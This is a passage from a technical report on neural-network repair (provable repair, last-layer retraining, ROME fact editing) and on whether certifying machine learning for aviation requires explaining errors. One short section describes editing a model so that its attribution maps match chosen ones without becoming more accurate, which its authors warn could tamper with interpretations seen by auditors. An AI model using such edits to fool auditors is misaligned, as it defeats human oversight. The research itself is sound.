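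For a pedestrian detector that fails on 100 foggy photographs, we would measure efficacy on those 100, generalisation on other foggy photographs and drawdown on clear ones. Drawdown is a net figure, so if a repair makes the detector fail on 50 clear photographs it used to get right and succeed on 50 it used to get wrong, the drawdown is zero. Counting the inputs that go from right to wrong is safer.

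### Solving for new weights

The usual repair is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little more on the inputs it got wrong. This may not fix all of those errors, and it can make the model worse at things it learned earlier. *Provable repair* instead expresses the required behaviour as constraints and solves for weights that meet them.

Let the model be $f(x)=0.3x$, and suppose it must output at least 1 at $x=2$ and less than 0.5 at $x=1$. It outputs 0.3 at $x=1$, which is fine, but only 0.6 at $x=2$. If we can change only the slope $w$, the first requirement needs $w\ge0.5$ and the second needs $w<0.5$, so no slope works. If we can also add an offset $b$, the requirements are

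$$2w+b\ge1,\qquad w+b<0.5$$

A slope of 0.6 with an offset of −0.2 meets both, with outputs of 1 and 0.4.

A *linear programme* finds the smallest change that satisfies a list of linear inequalities like these. Each inequality must allow equality, so an engineer would replace "less than" with "at most" and add a margin, such as an output of at most 0.4 at $x=1$. The smallest total change to slope and offset is then the one above.

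The original slope was too low, because the output has to rise by more than 0.5 between the two points. But changing the slope alone cannot repair the model, so a repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct.

In a ReLU network, each weight can affect both a neuron's slope and the point where it switches on, as $w$ does in $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-1)$. At $x=0.8$, raising $w$ from 1 leaves the output at 0 until $w$ passes 1.25, and then the output starts to rise. The output is therefore not a linear function of the weight, and finding a provable repair for even one layer is intractable in the worst case.

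Sotoudeh and Thakur get round this by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy has the original weights and decides which neurons are on. The second computes the output, and the repair changes only one layer of it. If $\Delta$ is the change to that layer's weights, the new output on input $x$ is exactly $N(x)+J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. The smallest repair solves

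$$\min_\Delta\|\Delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_x\big(N(x)+J_x\Delta\big)\le b_x\ \text{ for every } x \text{ to repair}$$

Here $A_x$ and $b_x$ encode the required answer, such as "the score for *pedestrian* must be the highest". If there is no solution, the solver proves that no change to that layer of the second copy would be enough.

The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. Changing the second copy does not move the borders between the regions where the network is linear, and if the output is acceptable at every corner of such a region, it is acceptable everywhere inside. But the output can now jump at a border. In the example, raising $w$ from 1 to 2 in the second copy alone makes the output jump from 0 to 1 at $x=1$.

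### How far provable repairs reach

Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs of a kind that such networks often misclassify. Before the repair, it classified 18.6% of them correctly, compared with 93.6% of ordinary photographs. Seven of the ten layers they tried could be repaired so that the network classified all 752 correctly, two provably could not, and the computation for the other ran out of time. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4, depending on its settings. They could not measure generalisation because the 752 photographs shared no feature that would define a set of similar ones.

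In their next experiment, the failures did have a common feature, fog. A network read 96.5% of clear handwritten digits correctly but only 19.5% of foggy ones. The researchers took up to 100 digits and required the network to read each one correctly at every level of fog between the clear image and the foggy one. The table gives the results for 100 digits, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain on other foggy digits | Loss on clear digits |
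|---|---|---|
| Provable repair of the second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable repair of the third layer | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, slower learning rate | 60.0 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning, faster learning rate | 37.7 | 31.4 |

Even after the better of the two provable repairs, the model still misclassified about a third of the foggy digits outside the repair set, which the proof doesn't cover. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on those digits, although it guaranteed nothing about fog levels between its samples. The практical benefit of provable repair was reliability, since fine-tuning could perform very badly with a different learning rate.

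Provable repair did best on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where a written safety property defines which advice is allowed. The researchers repaired the network on ten flat slices through the input space, which was possible only by changing the last layer. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and broke none of 5,466 correct cases, whereas fine-tuning broke 650.

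Later methods removed some of the restrictions. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the second copy by adding constraints that fix which neurons are on for each repaired input. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) extended provable repair to transformers that classify images. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) instead attaches a small patch network to each faulty region. However, *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) reports that later work showed this method to be neither sound nor complete.

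Tao and Thakur's own method covers every input in a region without listing the region's corners, of which a 20-dimensional box has about a million. It works rather like interval arithmetic with the new weights left unknown. A linear programme then chooses weights that keep the output range within the required limits. The method repaired all 423 cases they took from a 2022 competition for verifiers, each in at most 45 seconds. The competition supplied no data for measuring accuracy, so they could not tell whether the repairs had made the models less accurate.

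They could measure it on CIFAR-10, where they repaired 50 foggy photographs along with every slightly altered version of each. All 50 repairs succeeded, and the network also classified 189 of 200 variants correctly. These variants were an easy test of generalisation, because they showed the same 50 scenes at other levels of corruption. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 79.2% to 75.3%. A rival method, which trained for robustness until the network passed verification, repaired all 50 photographs and got all 200 variants right. It met the first two conditions but badly failed the third, because accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 57.1%.

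Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, apply the idea to discrimination between individuals, requiring that a model's decision stay consistent when a sensitive attribute changes. They report that their repairs generalise to up to 95.93% of full datasets and 93.16% of the input space. As with ACAS Xu, it helps that people can write the requirement down. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that this may not be possible for a chatbot.

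### Repair through data and the last layer

When nobody can write down the requirement, engineers can change the training examples instead. One added example repaired the threshold model, and Xiao and Aranguri made a language model less harmful by swapping answers in its training pairs. But data repairs can have side effects too. Wang and colleagues' reweighted reward model got worse on some safety-related questions.

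A small amount of data may be enough to repair a shortcut if the network has already learned the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on the Waterbirds photographs. In the worst group, their standard network classified 73.8% of the birds correctly on the original backgrounds and 93.7% on plain grey. For a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

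If that is the cause, the early layers do not need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of held-out pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average weighted by how common each group was in training.

| Task (shortcut) | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
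|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair in portraits (gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, this slightly beat the 91.4% achieved by a leading method that trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. The new layer also worked on test pictures not used to train it, which supports the explanation.

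However, average accuracy fell in all four tasks. On Waterbirds, the average error rose from 1.9% to 5.8%. If birds in deployment appear on the same mix of backgrounds as in training, the repaired model makes about three times as many mistakes as the original. It is better only if birds on mismatched backgrounds will be more common, or if errors on them matter more. Choosing between the models therefore requires knowing the operational domain as well as the shortcut.

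The repair can also fail when the early layers have not learned enough. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a car or truck below. The correct label depended on the photograph, but in one version the digit always matched the label during training. That was the only version in which a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy. In another test, they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34%, while training the whole network on the same altered images raised it to 81.4%.

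According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and others removed the method's need for a balanced set in 2023 by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. Lee and others found that different kinds of shift call for retraining different layers. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried the original method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to shortcuts. Retraining the last layer can reduce the weight on a shortcut, but the earlier layers still compute it.

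### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

Last-layer retraining worked by changing the part of the model where the explanation had located the fault. For facts in language models, however, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between where a model stores a fact and the best place to change it.

They located facts by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the internal representation of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied the values from a few neighbouring layers of the clean run into the noisy run and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

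$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A value near 1 means that those layers carry the information needed for the answer.

To change facts, they used ROME, which alters one weight matrix in a chosen layer. Its designers had picked an early-to-middle layer because tracing effects were, on average, strongest there. The main measure of success was the *rewrite score*, the rise in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest possible rise. An edit that takes the new answer from 0.2 to 0.9 scores $0.7/0.8=0.875$. Two further scores measure the other conditions of a good repair. After an edit that moves Paris to Italy, the model should also put Paris in Italy when the question is reworded, and it should still put Marseille in France.

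Hase and colleagues tried editing 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, already completed correctly, testing each edit at several layers. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

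Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't explain the whole result, because the researchers repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

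Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy name, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself. Even there it added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The main result also held for a second model, a second dataset, another way of locating facts and the two further scores.

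The best defence of tracing, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that it finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. Similarly, in the example of the cow on the beach, a change to the shape signal could make up for a fault elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing that the last word of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better when it edits there.

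The result covers only short English prompts about simple facts, models of at most six billion weights, and whole layers rather than smaller parts. Hase and colleagues still think that understanding a model's mechanism will probably help people edit it at least sometimes.

The choice of which layer to change still matters a great deal, as it did with ROME. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs networks by changing selected neurons, and reports the results of changing one layer at a time. Under a simple adversarial attack, a digit classifier's accuracy was 5.3%. Changes in the first layer raised it to 63.7%, but changes in the second or third raised it to only 10.8% and 9% respectively. The first-layer changes also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits the least, from 97.7% to 97.5%. People could, however, find the best layer by trying each in turn.

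Besides helping to choose which layer to repair, an explanation can specify how the repaired network should behave. *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules about a network's behaviour from which of its neurons are active. The repair tool NNrepair uses these rules as its specification, and a solver looks for weight changes that make the network follow them. Because the rules come from the network itself, the repair depends on whether they are correct for the inputs the network got wrong.

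### Attribution maps that look right

Engineers can also change what an explanation shows without improving the model. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) uses linear programmes to edit a model so that its feature attributions match chosen ones. On 200 sentences whose sentiment a small Llama 3 model had misclassified, the edit made its attributions match those of a larger model that had classified them correctly. The share of constraints met rose from 38% to 100%, while the model's accuracy on separate sentences went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

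A small Qwen 3 model improved from 85.9% to 88.1% after the same edit, so editing sometimes helps. But the Llama result shows that a model can produce the expected attributions on chosen inputs without becoming more accurate on others. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use their method to tamper with a model's interpretation. An auditor who relies on attribution maps would need to check them on inputs the developer did not choose.

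### Why an explanation still helps

A repair can succeed without an explanation. Finding weights that made SqueezeNet correctly classify all 752 photographs it had got wrong did not require knowing why it had failed on them, and ROME can change a fact stored in a model without editing the layers where tracing locates it. A correct explanation can also be insufficient for a repair. In the linear example, the slope was too low, but changing it alone could not meet both requirements.

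An explanation gives a reason to expect a repair to hold on untested inputs. A proof gives a stronger reason, but only for inputs in the repaired region. For Waterbirds, the network already recognised the birds, so there was reason to expect that a new last layer would work on new pictures of mismatched birds, and it did. Nobody had explained what the 752 photographs had in common, so there was no basis for predicting which other photographs the repair would fix.

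In the linear model, a slope of 1 with an offset of −1 also meets both requirements, giving 1 at $x=2$ and 0 at $x=1$. The two repairs disagree at $x=3$, where the smaller change gives 1.6 and the larger one gives 2, and the requirements don't determine which is right. Suppose an engineer discovers that $x$ comes from a gauge that reads 1 too high, and that the model should output the true quantity. The required function is then $x-1$, so the larger change is right everywhere and the smaller one is wrong at $x=3$. The engineer could still be mistaken about the gauge, which might read correctly above 2.5. Measuring the true quantity once when the gauge reads 3 would test both the explanation and the repair.

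## Whether certification requires errors to be explained

Engineers can repair and release most models without knowing why a repair worked, but in aviation an authority must accept the system before it is released. Pagetti (2023) defines certification as the evaluation of an argument meant to convince people that a system complies with the regulations, and notes that the accepted way to show compliance is to follow a mature standard. Some safety engineers doubt that any such argument can succeed for a critical learned component if its developers cannot explain its errors.

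### How aviation software is approved

Safety analysts limit how often aircraft hardware may fail, but set no such limit for software. Pai explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process instead. Each program gets a *development assurance level*, which rises with the harm its failure could cause. DO-178C, the main standard, has 71 objectives at the highest level and 26 at the lowest level that has any objectives.

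Much of this work is tracing the links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose the crew must get a warning when the aircraft is moving and less than 85 metres from a restricted area. The developers must be able to point to the code that implements this requirement and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and have to justify or remove any line they can't trace, because it may do something unintended.

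For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The warning needs three tests: moving and close, moving but far away, and stationary but close. If a programmer forgot to check for movement, the last test would expose the mistake.

None of this produces a failure rate, but it gives people reasons to believe that the program has no dangerous fault at all. Let $c$ be the probability that it has none, and $p$ its failure rate per hour if it has one. The probability of $n$ hours without a dangerous failure is then

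$$c+(1-c)(1-p)^n$$

With $c=0.9$, this stays above 90% however large $n$ is. Failure-free operation can then raise confidence quickly. If $p$ is one in 10,000, 30,000 hours without a failure raise the probability that the program is fault-free from 90% to 99.4%.

A learned model that has made errors in testing has $c=0$, so only $(1-p)^n$ is left and the result depends on the measured error rate. Cofer (2023), in a talk for Collins Aerospace, points out that neither a network's weights nor its lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. It is therefore unclear how developers could show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Coverage tests reveal little, because a network's code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and a few images run every line whether the weights are well trained or random.

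### The argument for explanation

The argument that certification requires explanation has five steps:

1. High-assurance uses need error rates far below those that learned models reach.
2. Testing cannot show that a model has such a low error rate.
3. Learned errors are systematic and may coincide, so engineers cannot assume that redundancy multiplies reliability.
4. Only someone who knows where and why errors occur can remove them or put a limit on them.
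5. Explaining the errors is therefore a prerequisite for certification.

Ledinot and colleagues defend a closely related argument. They conclude that three remedies together would not close the gap between their ceiling of one error in 1,000 inferences and their target of one in 100,000. The remedies are putting the model inside a fault-tolerant architecture, developing it under a disciplined process, and applying the usual assurance to the software and hardware that run it. According to *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance*, other engineers expect safety nets and development assurance to overcome the gap, and so see no real concern.

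The volume-based checks that Ledinot and colleagues propose would show where a model is wrong but not why. So even if they are right about the ceiling, their argument supports only locating errors, not explaining them.

### Whether learned models have a ceiling

The supposed ceiling isn't a fixed number. *A Geometric Perspective*, the earlier of the two works, put it at about one error in 100.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an accuracy of 97.0% on the ImageNet photographs with a common requirement of one error in a billion, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The comparison is rough. The 97.0%, from a 2019 paper, is the share of pictures whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right only about 84% of the time. The one-in-a-billion requirement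 usually applies to an hour of flight, not to a picture. A camera recording ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every mistake were catastrophic, the error rate per picture would have to be below $3\times10^{-14}$.

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) worked through one example from the railways and one from the car industry. In both, they found that learned models fell far short of the safety objectives.

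On easier tasks, learned models already do better than one error in 1,000. One of the digit classifiers described earlier distinguished 0 from 4 with 99.95% accuracy, and *AlgZoo*'s ten-weight network gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. So learning from examples doesn't inherently limit models to one error in 1,000, but neither task is much like recognising pedestrians in traffic.

Part of the apparent ceiling may come from the measurements. If one test label in 200 is wrong, a perfect model will seem to make errors on 0.5% of the test set. The usual ImageNet test uses 50,000 pictures, and by the rule of three even a flawless run would show only that the error rate is below $6\times10^{-5}$. Still, better labels are unlikely to remove the shortfall for cameras in uncontrolled surroundings, which is several orders of magnitude.

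### What testing and redundancy can show

Nobody can test a system for long enough to show a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, so developers need some other reason for confidence. This does not by itself rule out certification, because authorities already certify conventional software that has the same limitation.

The target that Ledinot and colleagues set is easier to test, since running the 300,000 error-free inferences it requires takes considerable resources but is possible. The main obstacle to meeting it is the models' high error rate rather than the difficulty of measuring that rate.

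Redundancy seems like an easy way to reduce the errors. Suppose two models each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either model detects one. If the misses were independent, only one pedestrian in a million would be missed by both. To meet a target of one in 100,000, the models don't need to be fully independent. The second can miss up to 1% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, which is ten times its usual rate.

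That 1% is hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, the team needs 300 pedestrians that the first model missed and the second one saw. If the first model misses one in 1,000, the team has to test about 300,000 pedestrians to collect them, as many as it would need to test the pair directly. The same calculation applies to a monitor meant to catch 99% of a model's errors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise hold that engineers cannot validate an assumption that failures are independent.

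The car would also brake whenever either model gave a false alarm. If each model gives a false alarm on one picture in 1,000 and processes ten pictures a second, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 50 seconds on average.

Knowing where the errors lie could greatly reduce the number of pictures needed for testing. Suppose the first model misses half of the pedestrians in fog and none in clear weather. Then 600 foggy pictures are enough to collect 300 misses. But the team first has to establish that the model makes no errors in clear weather, and showing that the error rate there is below one in 100,000 takes another 300,000 pictures.

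Only a proof or an understanding of the mechanism could replace those tests. For the ten-weight network, researchers worked out from the weights that it can fail only when its two inputs are almost equal. No feasible number of tests could have ruled out errors everywhere else. This is the best evidence that certification needs explanation, although it comes from a network small enough to analyse by hand.

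### Whether removing errors requires knowing their cause

Certification does not always require errors to be explained. The SqueezeNet repair showed that engineers can provably remove known errors without knowing why they occurred. A verifier can prove that a network satisfies a safety property without any explanation of how training produced its weights. An operator who knows that a driving model fails in fog can forbid its use in fog, whatever the cause of the failure.

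Explaining every error that a team has seen is also not enough, because certification has to cover errors that nobody has seen yet. A statistical rule known as *Good–Turing estimation* gives an idea of how many are left. Suppose 300,000 test inferences produce 300 failures, the engineers find the cause of each, and 30 of the causes have produced only one failure. The rule uses these 30 to estimate how often failures from new causes will appear:

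$$\frac{30}{300{,}000}=10^{-4}$$

If the engineers repair every known cause perfectly, the model will still fail about once in 10,000 times, for reasons not on their list. That is a tenth of the original error rate but still ten times the target. To do better, the team needs an explanation that covers unobserved errors, as the one for the ten-weight network does.

The claim is more plausible for a narrower set of uses. An explanation may be unavoidable if the required error rate is too low to test, nobody can write down a property to verify, and no simpler device can catch the model's mistakes. A camera that has to find pedestrians in ordinary traffic without help from other sensors meets all three conditions.

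### Guarding the model instead

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They conclude that engineers should avoid relying on the model and should guard it with simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, so that its errors do no harm.

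Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft can illustrate this. The maximum taxiing speed is 15.43 metres per second, the pilots take 3 seconds to react, and the aircraft can slow down by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$15.43\times3+\frac{15.43^2}{2\times6}\approx46+20=66\text{ metres}$$

A short conventional program could take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, look up the restricted areas on an airport map, and give a warning before the remaining distance falls to 66 metres. This program would not depend on a network recognising the sign.

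A simple guard also avoids much of the trouble with independence. Two learned models may both fail on a hard input, but a guard without faults does not fail on hard inputs. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that the guard has no fault, and the model is wrong once in 1,000 times. The probability that both fail on a given input is then at most

$$0.001\times0.001=10^{-6}$$

This holds as long as finding a fault in the guard would not change anyone's estimate of the model's error rate. The 99.9% figure has to come from understanding the guard, so this approach still requires understanding, but of a component that people can understand.

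The weakness is that many guards have to perceive their surroundings. A map of the airport, for example, does not show a fuel truck parked on the taxiway. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need machine learning for this, and look for ways to reduce the trust placed in it, such as using diverse components or dividing the operational domain into small parts. The guard may at least have an easier task than the model. It might only need to detect a solid object ahead, without identifying it, and radar could be enough for that.

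### Statistical guarantees and less critical uses

A model's own uncertainty estimates could also help guard against its errors. The National Academies committee suggests that if a component could reliably estimate its uncertainty for each input, the rest of the system could use its output only when that uncertainty was low.

*Conformal prediction* gives a version of this with a proof. The team takes labelled examples held out from training and scores each by how little probability the model gave the correct label. For a 99% guarantee, it sets a cutoff that about 99% of these scores fall below. For a new picture, the system outputs every label whose score is below the cutoff. One picture might get only "pedestrian", and a harder one "pedestrian or cyclist". If new pictures come from the same distribution as the scored examples, the list contains the right label at least 99% of the time.

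This works for any model, and nobody has to explain the model's errors. But the 99% is an average over all pictures, so if the wrong lists are mostly for foggy ones, the guarantee can fail in a foggy winter. Strict guarantees also need a lot of data. To be wrong at most once in 100,000 times, the method needs at least 99,999 labelled examples. With fewer, the cutoff is so loose that the method lists every possible label. Alecu and colleagues raise questions about conformal prediction, and also about monitoring, diverse models, the option to reject an input, and repeated observations over time.

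Dietterich proposes to make accuracy independent of how often each situation occurs. Developers would collect training data for every scenario, sample the riskier ones more heavily, verify the model and collect more examples as needed. With 100 scenarios, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each takes 3,000 error-free tests per scenario, or 300,000 in total. The guarantee would hold through a foggy winter, but a scenario missing from the list could still break it. The National Academies committee sees the same problem in detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Such detectors work only if the training data vary in all the important ways in which new inputs will differ, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

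Ordinary testing may be enough for less critical uses, such as Pai's warning system, which only backs up the pilots. Such uses also let engineers gain experience before they give learned components more responsibility. However, the system's low rating depends on how the pilots behave. If they stop looking for signs because the system nearly always warns them, the same failure becomes more dangerous, even though the model hasn't changed.

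### What the authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into the most detail. It published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). In the concept paper, EASA asks applicants to give quantified generalisation bounds and check them on test data. For large networks, the useful figure will probably come from held-out examples.

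The concept paper also includes explainability objectives for two groups. Developers and accident investigators need to understand how the model behaves, while pilots and other users need to understand a particular output in time to act on it. Neither group's objectives require a causal explanation of every remaining error. A separate part on safety risk mitigation covers extra protection for cases where developers cannot explain the "black box" well enough. EASA therefore expects that some approved systems will not be fully understood.

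EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published its first proposal, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, adjusts the assurance requirements to their effect on safety, and includes explainability among its main elements. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to issue its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also published a new version of the concept paper, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

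The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US have been writing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In the plan Pagetti presented in 2023, the standard covers the operational domain, the training data, and the design and verification of the model, while DO-178C continues to apply to conventional software. Pai wrote in 2025 that the industry guidelines were still in preparation and that the available guidance did not explain how to derive a model's required accuracy from the safety target for the whole system.

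The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and working through industry standards. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap isn't a regulation and imposes no duty to explain errors.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as critical infrastructure and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act's full requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to medical devices. For cars, trains and civil aircraft, the EU will mainly write the requirements into each sector's existing laws.

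The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their outputs. A provider that learns such a system presents a risk must investigate the causes. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring an explanation of an error, but it applies only after a problem has come to light. None of the authorities requires a model's remaining errors to be explained as a general condition of approval.

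### What research agencies ask for

The National Academies committee lists the ability to explain errors among the needs of safety-critical systems. Engineers should be able to trace an error either to the relevant training data or to an input outside the operational domain. The committee also says that learned components will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this, so it treats explanation as one safeguard among several.

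The National Academies committee's research agenda lists three gaps that are directly relevant to the frameworks in this field. The first concerns shortcuts. Developers who anticipate a misleading correlation can choose training data that break it. But the committee wants a guarantee that every relationship a model learns has a causal basis, and methods that aim for this often need controlled interventions, which may be hard to carry out in safety-critical settings.

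The committee compares attribution methods, which point to parts of an image or to training examples, to debuggers for ordinary software. These methods can help people find and repair shortcuts, but they take too much labour, so the committee asks for methods that scale.

According to the paper, formal verification is orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use, since researchers mostly test verifiers on small collections of images. The paper also argues that proofs about small changes to pixels may not be the most useful, because a change in the weather usually cannot be described that way. It suggests learning such changes with a generative model and then verifying against them, much as Wong and Kolter proposed.

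The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has gone further in asking for causes. DARPA wrote *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university teams, with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after a workshop with eight leading AI companies. The guide's first challenge on interpretability is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. The explanations must make testable causal claims, so that operators can predict and audit a model's behaviour. Another challenge is to find the root cause when a system fails only after a long series of steps and nobody can inspect its internals. DARPA also wants automated explanations, but warns that these could be fluent and wrong, leading people to trust a system too much.

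A separate DARPA programme, AI Quantified (AIQ), studies whether mathematics and better measurements can guarantee an AI system's capabilities. Such a guarantee could resemble a bound and would not have to explain the remaining errors.

In the UK, ARIA's work on mathematics for safe AI began with an approach in which researchers would build a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings, specify acceptable outcomes, and prove that the system's actions stay within the specification. Such a proof could make the system safe to use without explaining the network inside it, provided the model of the surroundings was accurate enough. But ARIA also funds Murfet's project on singular learning theory and Rosser's on tracing misbehaviour to a stage of training, and both try to find out why models go wrong.
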